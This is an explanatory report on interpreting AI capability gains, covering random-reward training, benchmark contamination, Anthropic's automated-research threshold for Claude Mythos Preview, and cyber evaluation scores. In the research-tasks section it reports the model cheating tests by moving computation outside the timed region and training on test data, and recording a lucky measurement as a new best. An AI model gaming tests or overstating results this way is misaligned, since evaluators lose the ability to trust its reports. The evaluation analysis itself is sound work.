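Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more frequent use of what they call code reasoning. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short Python program and predicts its output without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH500 answers contained Python. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it used code, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%.

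If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the total score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%,

a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4 observed. This is only a rough guide, because the model may have used code on the problems that suited it best.

The researchers tested this more directly, without any training, by forcing the model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with code, scoring 39.9% with it and 61.5% without it. Training improved Qwen2.5-7B largely by making it write less code, so two models from the same family made similar gains through opposite changes in how often they wrote code.

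The researchers also tried withholding the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding any boxed answer then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model still got practice putting its answers in a box, so that practice alone can't explain the original 13.8-point gain. But rewarding wrong answers without Python raised the MATH500 score as much as before and still produced smaller gains on harder tests, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training may strengthen.

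Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of a feature of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, rewards that would push it further away have no effect, but those that would bring it back still do. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and corrections occur in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, has any effect, so on average clipping raises the probability of tokens that were already very likely.

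When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although scores in individual runs sometimes rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words) and provide no informative signal.

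### Answers the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test. They cut off MATH500 questions partway and had models continue them. One question was about how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

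These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions. That is more than the 49.4% it scored on complete questions at the start of Shao and colleagues' experiment, with Qwen's default instructions. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Without that format, it scored about as high as the trained models eventually did, so much of the apparent gain may be recovery from a bad starting prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on the original experiments, describes an irrelevant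 prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points compared with the default.

Because Qwen can recite the questions, memory could have produced the gains. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards raised performance steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding only incorrect answers made performance collapse.

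They conclude that the gains on MATH500 come from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards do not improve mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence against the coding habit as an explanation, because writing code without running it may help less with long decimal calculations than with competition problems. New competition problems of matched difficulty would be a better test, but AIME 2025 has too few of them to settle the question.

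Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems. This also counts against simple recall, because a memorised answer would then be wrong. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised types of problem and a method for each. If so, leaked data and the coding habit are partly the same explanation.

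Wu and colleagues cite the similarity of answers before and after training as further evidence of recall. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic, where 1 means identical text. However, arithmetic answers contain long strings of digits, which could easily vary more whether or not the model remembered the MATH500 solutions.

### Replications and replies up to 2026

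Later studies have reproduced the effect but disagree on its cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gained from incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo models did not. It links the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. In its internal tests, the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A change in the model's habits would produce the same pattern, so selecting questions this way assumes part of what the study is trying to show.

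*Olmo 3* (2025) used random rewards to check whether its training data contained test questions. Scores didn't improve on any benchmark, which the developers took as a sign that they had removed those questions. The result would also fit a model that had no useful habit for random rewards to amplify. The lack of improvement alone can't prove that the data are clean, because a model may have memorized leaked answers that random rewards don't bring out.

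*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning can hide the signs that a model was trained on benchmark data, sometimes leaving contamination detectors little better than guessing. Evaluators should therefore check for contamination in the model from before that training as well as in the finished one.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis published in October, still treats the question as open. Besides the coding habit and contamination, it lists the strength of the starting model as a possible cause, partly because gains have also appeared outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their differing results don't necessarily contradict each other.

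None of these explanations implies that random rewards teach the model new mathematics, because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Correct rewards might teach it some. They added 7.7 points more than random rewards on MATH500, but this difference does not measure new ability, since the two kinds of training may have improved different answers. Better evidence is that, under correct rewards, the model used code more at first and then less, while its accuracy without code improved.

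On the new arithmetic problems, correct rewards also took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This makes it less likely that training only surfaced an ability, meaning that it made the model use something it could already do. But 16 attempts can miss a rare success. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability

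1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. An ability that training seems to have added after a test with 16 attempts would therefore probably show up in the base model if it were given several hundred. Venhoff and colleagues found that small nudges to a base model recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which also suggests that much of what looks new was already there.

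### The same practice for every model

Training can favour a test without including any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to add instructions and exam-style questions to their main training data. Apart from random error, their equation was

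A = r + α max(0, log C − c) + δN.

A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy from guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in its main training. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α is how fast it rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. δ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

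The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and δ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. If an older model scores 30% and a newer one 49%, and both reach 55% after the same practice, the 19 points of apparent progress would have come from practice that the newer model had already had.

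Two further experiments support this reading. Giving the practice to only some of the older models recreated the gap between generations, and then giving it to all of them removed the gap. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a school science test unrelated to the ARC puzzles), newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorising the questions would not explain why the advantage appeared only in that style, so skill with the format is the more likely cause.

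The mathematics result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 problems can teach a model both mathematics and the format of a test. The result shows that practice could account for the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage was illusory. The study predates most models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence of how much those models have improved.

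Later work has found similar effects. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training on GSM8K raised a model's MATH500 score by 13 points under strict marking, but by only 3 under marking that was more lenient about the form of an answer. Most of the improvement that carried over from GSM8K to MATH500 was therefore in answer format. *Olmo 3* reports that the data a base model sees late in its main training can determine whether reinforcement learning then leads to longer and more complex reasoning. Two models given the same reinforcement learning can therefore differ in how well their earlier training prepared them for it.

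### Dividing a gain between format and skill

Zeng and colleagues used the Shapley rule to divide the gains of models trained to predict their own behaviour. Let p be the share of readable answers and q their average score, with 0 and 1 marking the values before and after training. The total score is pq, and the two contributions are

format = (p₁ − p₀)(q₀ + q₁)/2,

skill = (q₁ − q₀)(p₀ + p₁)/2.

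For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 62% of the gain came from giving answers in a format the grader could read, and 38% came from better predictions. Better predictions accounted for 45% of the gain for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B had the smallest total gain.

GPT-OSS-20B's early failures suggest why format mattered so much. In seven of 12 training runs, the model used its whole token budget on reasoning in its first recorded attempt and never gave an answer. By the end of training, it answered in the required format in every run.

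The division is arithmetically exact, but the part labeled "skill" may not measure skill accurately. If the newly readable answers were mostly to difficult questions, they would lower q₁ and hide some improvement in prediction. On a mathematics test, q could also rise because the model recalled more leaked answers, and that rise would be included in the skill part.

### Controls for each explanation

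*Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 conference version, recommends random or wrong rewards as a standard control for new training methods. Other explanations need other controls:

| Explanation for the gain | Control | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards taught the model something | Train a copy with random rewards | The copy gains as much in the same way |
| The model recalled leaked answers | Use new questions of the same kind and difficulty | The gain is just as large |
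| The model used an old habit more often | Prevent both versions from using the habit | The gain is just as large |
| The model learned the answer format | Accept readable answers in any form | The gain is just as large |
| The newer version had more task practice | Give both versions the same practice | The gap remains |
| Training surfaced an existing ability | Give the old version better prompts and many attempts | The old version still fails |

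Testing on new questions can distinguish recall from a habit, because a useful habit should help on those questions too. Preventing the habit can distinguish its effect from other improvements, as the experiments without Python did. The last control is never conclusive, because a better prompt might always exist.

An assessment of how dangerous a model is should include abilities that were hidden until a prompt or further training brought them out, but should not count them as growth between versions. Anyone could have typed the sentence about Python that added 15 points. If a sentence like that brought out a dangerous ability in an old model, the model was already dangerous and its earlier assessment was too low. If bringing out the ability takes further training, the danger depends on who can train the model, which for open weights means anyone with suitable hardware.

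Surfacing can still increase the danger by making an ability reliable. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and training raises success on each from 60% to 90%. Even if the model could already perform every step, its success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.6% to 35%. Recall also needs separate treatment, because a memorized hazardous procedure may be what an evaluator is worried about, even though a memorized answer to a leaked mathematics question is of no use elsewhere.

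*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards to find out what a model can already do, and discusses whether this reveals existing knowledge or supplies what was missing. Random rewards contain no information about correct answers, so they are less likely than training on solutions to teach the model something new. But they can easily miss an ability. OLMo 2 gained almost nothing from random rewards and improved substantially with correct ones, so an evaluator could not take a lack of improvement from random rewards as proof that a dangerous ability was out of reach.

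## Claude Mythos Preview and the threshold for automated AI research

A capability threshold can depend on what caused an improvement as well as on which ability improved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has such a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold became hard to apply in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend on an aggregate index.

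The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. One is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

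Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But a laboratory's overall pace also depends on its staff, tools and computing power. If hiring and new chips doubled that pace, the laboratory would cross a threshold based on overall pace even though no feedback loop had begun. The company therefore counts only acceleration attributable to AI. It also doesn't assume that doubling staff or code per person doubles progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

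### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic measures its overall pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It applies Epoch AI's method to different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores with the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain.

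To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots each model's highest score against time, leaving out any model that did not beat all earlier ones. It then splits the plot at a breakpoint, fits a straight line to each part and compares the slopes:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, each at the release of an earlier model. These two give the ends of the range:

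| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 / 15.5 = 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 67.4 / 15.7 = 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows. The later slope more than doubles because the period after Opus 4.6 is only two months long, from 5 February to 7 April 2026. A slope of 67.4 points a year over those two months is a rise of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the same rise would have given a slope of about 45 and a ratio of 2.9. The ratio is therefore good evidence that the trend steepened, but it doesn't reliably measure by how much.

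Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable but concedes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It also refitted the index as of each past release date to see whether every new model at first looks like a break in the trend.

Anthropic says the greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, so the index may give more weight to the abilities its staff are trying to improve.

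### Four reasons for not crediting AI

The bend does not show what caused it. Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to particular research advances and asked the people involved, who said they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews about major advances can also miss routine help. If a model fixes bugs so that a team can test ten ideas instead of five, the team may not credit the model for the idea that worked.

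Anthropic also notes that the bend reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI that caused it must have been an earlier model. This is correct, but it isn't evidence against AI being the cause. If Opus 4.6 had doubled the pace of research, a more capable successor would probably do the same, and both would cross the threshold.

Readers can partly check the argument about productivity. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. A doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Suppose that progress depends on productivity in this way:

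pace multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε.

If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, then ε = log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then raises the pace by only 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would raise it by about 75%, which implies an ε of about 0.40:

| ε | Pace after a fourfold productivity gain | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
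|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 40-fold |
| 0.40 (implied by Greenblatt) | 1.75 times | 5.6-fold |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 4-fold |

Both estimates put the effect below a doubling, but they differ greatly on how close it came to one. The fourfold figure is also uncertain, because it came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, said in a statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it suspected staff had overestimated their gains. An overestimate would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion.

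The last reason is that early claims about the model's research contributions were overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that these were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that it focused on positive claims, so its follow-up could reveal exaggeration but not contributions that nobody had noticed. Reliable execution could also speed up research a great deal, even if the model had no ideas of its own.

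The interviews are the strongest evidence against AI being the main cause, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Outsiders also cannot check the early claims, the internal benchmark scores, or the estimate of how progress depends on productivity, for which Anthropic gives no figure.

### How an unchanged trend can hide acceleration

Anthropic also uses the index to rule acceleration out. If overall progress has not sped up, it argues, one can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped it up either. That holds only if nothing else has slowed down, because

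slope ratio = effect of AI × effect of everything else.

If AI doubles the pace while other influences halve it, the ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the trend looks unchanged. Other influences could easily weaken, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeats its view from August 2026 that internal use of recent AI models was a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would have slowed without AI, AI was already speeding up research, and a steady index could not show by how much.

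The measured acceleration therefore depends on what Anthropic compares its current pace with. If AI only offsets a slowdown, the company is no faster than it was in the past, but it may still be twice as fast as people would have been without AI. The comparison without AI is closer to Anthropic's stated aim of measuring a model's own contribution, but it is much harder to make because nobody observes the pace without AI.

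### Which research abilities improved

Even an exact slope ratio would not have shown which research abilities had improved. Anthropic had some narrower evidence, beginning with a suite of research tasks:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Level equivalent to human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
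| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | over 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Anthropic had used this suite to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed the tasks probably lacked skills that research requires. By April 2026, recent models had passed the highest human level on nearly all the tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite for this purpose.

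Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on every task, but the size of each gain is doubtful. With an experimental scaffold (software that organises a model's work), Opus 4.6 had reached 427× on the first task, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard scaffold. Better elicitation of Opus 4.6 could therefore have closed the gap on that task.

The measured gain in language-model training depended on hardware. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that a fault in the test had let the processor vary between runs. On fixed hardware, Opus 4.6 scored 31× and Mythos Preview scored 61×, about twice as high, compared with one and a half times in the table. In the same re-run, Opus 4.8 scored 33×, well below Opus 4.7's 51×, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so its lower average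 probably reflects less persistence rather than less skill.

Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the part that the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded these trials. Including them would have made cheating look like research ability.

Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Claude Mythos Preview could do a researcher's job. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Respondents said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, at research taste and at checking its own work. Anthropic suspected that fewer respondents would answer positively after discussing the question with it, as had happened with the previous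 model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

METR had already criticized evidence of this kind. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had based its February 2026 determination mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's original review (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

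An external test shows separate abilities most clearly. Testers gave the models an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the four that Mythos Preview found.

Five insights are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If two models each had an independent 60% chance of finding each insight, the newer one would still lead by two or more about one time in six. The descriptions of the model's work are more informative. It tested hypotheses, fixed failures and reasoned competently about a complex problem, but it judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Time limits may have held it back, but the problem also had a clear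 measure of success and quick feedback, which many research problems lack.

Anthropic relies most on its own experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its notes was about 7.58. Such examples show that the model lacked scientific judgement, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could accelerate research, because a model with poor judgement could still speed up researchers who supply their own. Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that narrow abilities alone could dramatically accelerate research.

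### Later models on the trend

If Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, later models should have scored further and further above the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was closer to the line, at 1.0 point above it. But Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview widely only on 24 February, so it had little time to influence Opus 4.7.

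The models released after that provide a better test:

| Version of the index | Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

Mythos 5 appears twice because Anthropic re-estimates every score when it updates the data. Its score fell by 1.8 points between versions of the data although the model had not changed, so only scores from the same data version are comparable.

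Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored 2.4 points higher, as the old slope of 13.6 points per year predicts. Mythos 5.1 came 84 days later and gained another 2.5, slightly less than the predicted 3.1. The two gains total 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 at the old rate and 11 at double that rate. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that raised the whole trend line without making it steeper. The point estimates support this, but their intervals are wide. The intervals were also calculated by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the benchmarks, so they do not account for the possibility that the whole set favours certain abilities.

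Specific research abilities did not follow the index closely. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, and on an earlier version of the test Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, although the index ranks both pairs the other way round. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench.

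METR found that Mythos 5.1 was similarly uneven. It did markedly better than earlier public Claude models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR called this consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research, though it thought that Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. Its overall score was on trend, and so did not reflect the apparent above-trend gain in one kind of research work.

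METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on the same contest and on information from Anthropic. It still thought full automation of AI research was unlikely.

### METR's measurement of the pace

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data to study its pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been scored too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks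 than its competitors' models.

A single jump could account for part of this estimate. A year of progress at the old rate adds 13.6 points, and a jump of 5.8 brings the total to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted through evenly spaced models, with the jump in the middle of the year, would give about 1.6 times the old rate. That is within METR's interval but below its central estimate, which leaves some support for a lasting acceleration. METR's data also included unreleased models.

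METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview came about. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of Anthropic's example of a doubling. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were 1.3 or 3 times its old level. With the same 80% share, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.2 or 2.6 times its old level.

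Anthropic expressed less uncertainty in its public August report than in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

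Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic replied that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, and much of the rest concerned tasks with clear answers, where Claude models are strongest.

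## Claude Mythos Preview's cyber scores

In the spring of 2026, people looking at the same model disagreed about whether its cyber abilities had improved sharply. They disagreed even though cybersecurity tasks have clearer answers than most research, since a program either crashes or keeps running. One difficulty is that "cyber" covers at least three abilities.

The first ability, vulnerability discovery, is finding errors in software that someone could misuse. The second, exploitation, is using a known flaw to gain unauthorised control, for example to read data that the program should protect. The third is carrying out a long sequence of steps, often across several machines, to reach a goal such as control of a whole network. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it claimed a large improvement in each of the first two.

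### An index made mostly of exploitation tests

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

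Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, but some also require other abilities:

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must do | Main ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw | Make the program crash | Reproducing a known flaw |
| ExploitBench, ExploitGym | A description of a known flaw | Take control of the program | Exploitation |
| SCONE-Bench | The code of a financial contract | Find a flaw and steal simulated money | Finding and exploiting |
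| The UK institute's cyber ranges | Access to a simulated network | Complete a chain of attack steps | Long sequences |
| CTI-REALM | Reports about attackers | Write rules that detect them | Defence |

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and the ranges. A higher index could therefore reflect any of the three abilities. The results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are easier to interpret, because a model that already has a description of the flaw can't gain much from being better at finding flaws. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, according to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

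The seven-month cyber lead does not show that the model's cyber abilities improved more than its others. On Anthropic's general index, the model was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend, a lead well within the interval for the cyber lead. Mosk also writes that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

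Exploitation may consist of several abilities. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 targets, while Mythos Preview alone succeeded on another 56 and GPT-5.5 alone on another 26. The paper suggests that the two models use different strategies. But if two identical models each had a 70% chance of success on each of 190 targets, they would typically both succeed on about 93, and each would succeed alone on about 40. Luck could therefore explain much of the difference in which targets the models exploited, though not the imbalance between 56 and 26. Repeated attempts at each target would show whether the models have different strengths.

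### An early checkpoint and tests that were too easy

At first, many comparisons found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy of the model Anthropic saved before finishing it. According to Epoch AI, this version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version partners received in April was much stronger.

The early checkpoint was close on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of isolated skills. In these challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint solved 73% of expert-level challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later comparison, in which GPT-5.5 solved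 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

Other tests had become too easy to separate the leading models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts. A test can also stop separating models at scores well below 100%. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that the practical maximum score is below 95%.

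The institute also measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a length. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that both models exceeded the trend. But only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the tasks were too short to show how much further either model could go.

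### Long sequences of steps

The institute tests long sequences of steps in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit.

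The institute then tested the stronger checkpoint. These are the numbers of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack:

| Range | Early Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The difference between 6 and 3 is weak evidence by itself. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals after ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's three successes on Cooling Tower make a real difference more likely, because no other model had completed that range. The early checkpoint got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure does not show that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

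A model can complete more attack sequences without getting better at planning them, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently and one failure ends the attempt, completing 30% of attempts requires a 96.3% success rate per step, and completing 60% requires 98.4%. Raising the per-step rate by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry a failed step, but modest gains in exploitation could still cause much of the rise. This explanation fits Mythos Preview's scores on isolated challenges, which were also well above those of earlier Claude models.

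An evaluator could separate planning from exploitation by giving a model the result of any step it fails and seeing whether it can continue. This resembles the ARC experiments in which researchers supplied descriptions of the images. If an older model then completed the sequence as often as the newer one, its main weakness would have been carrying out individual steps.

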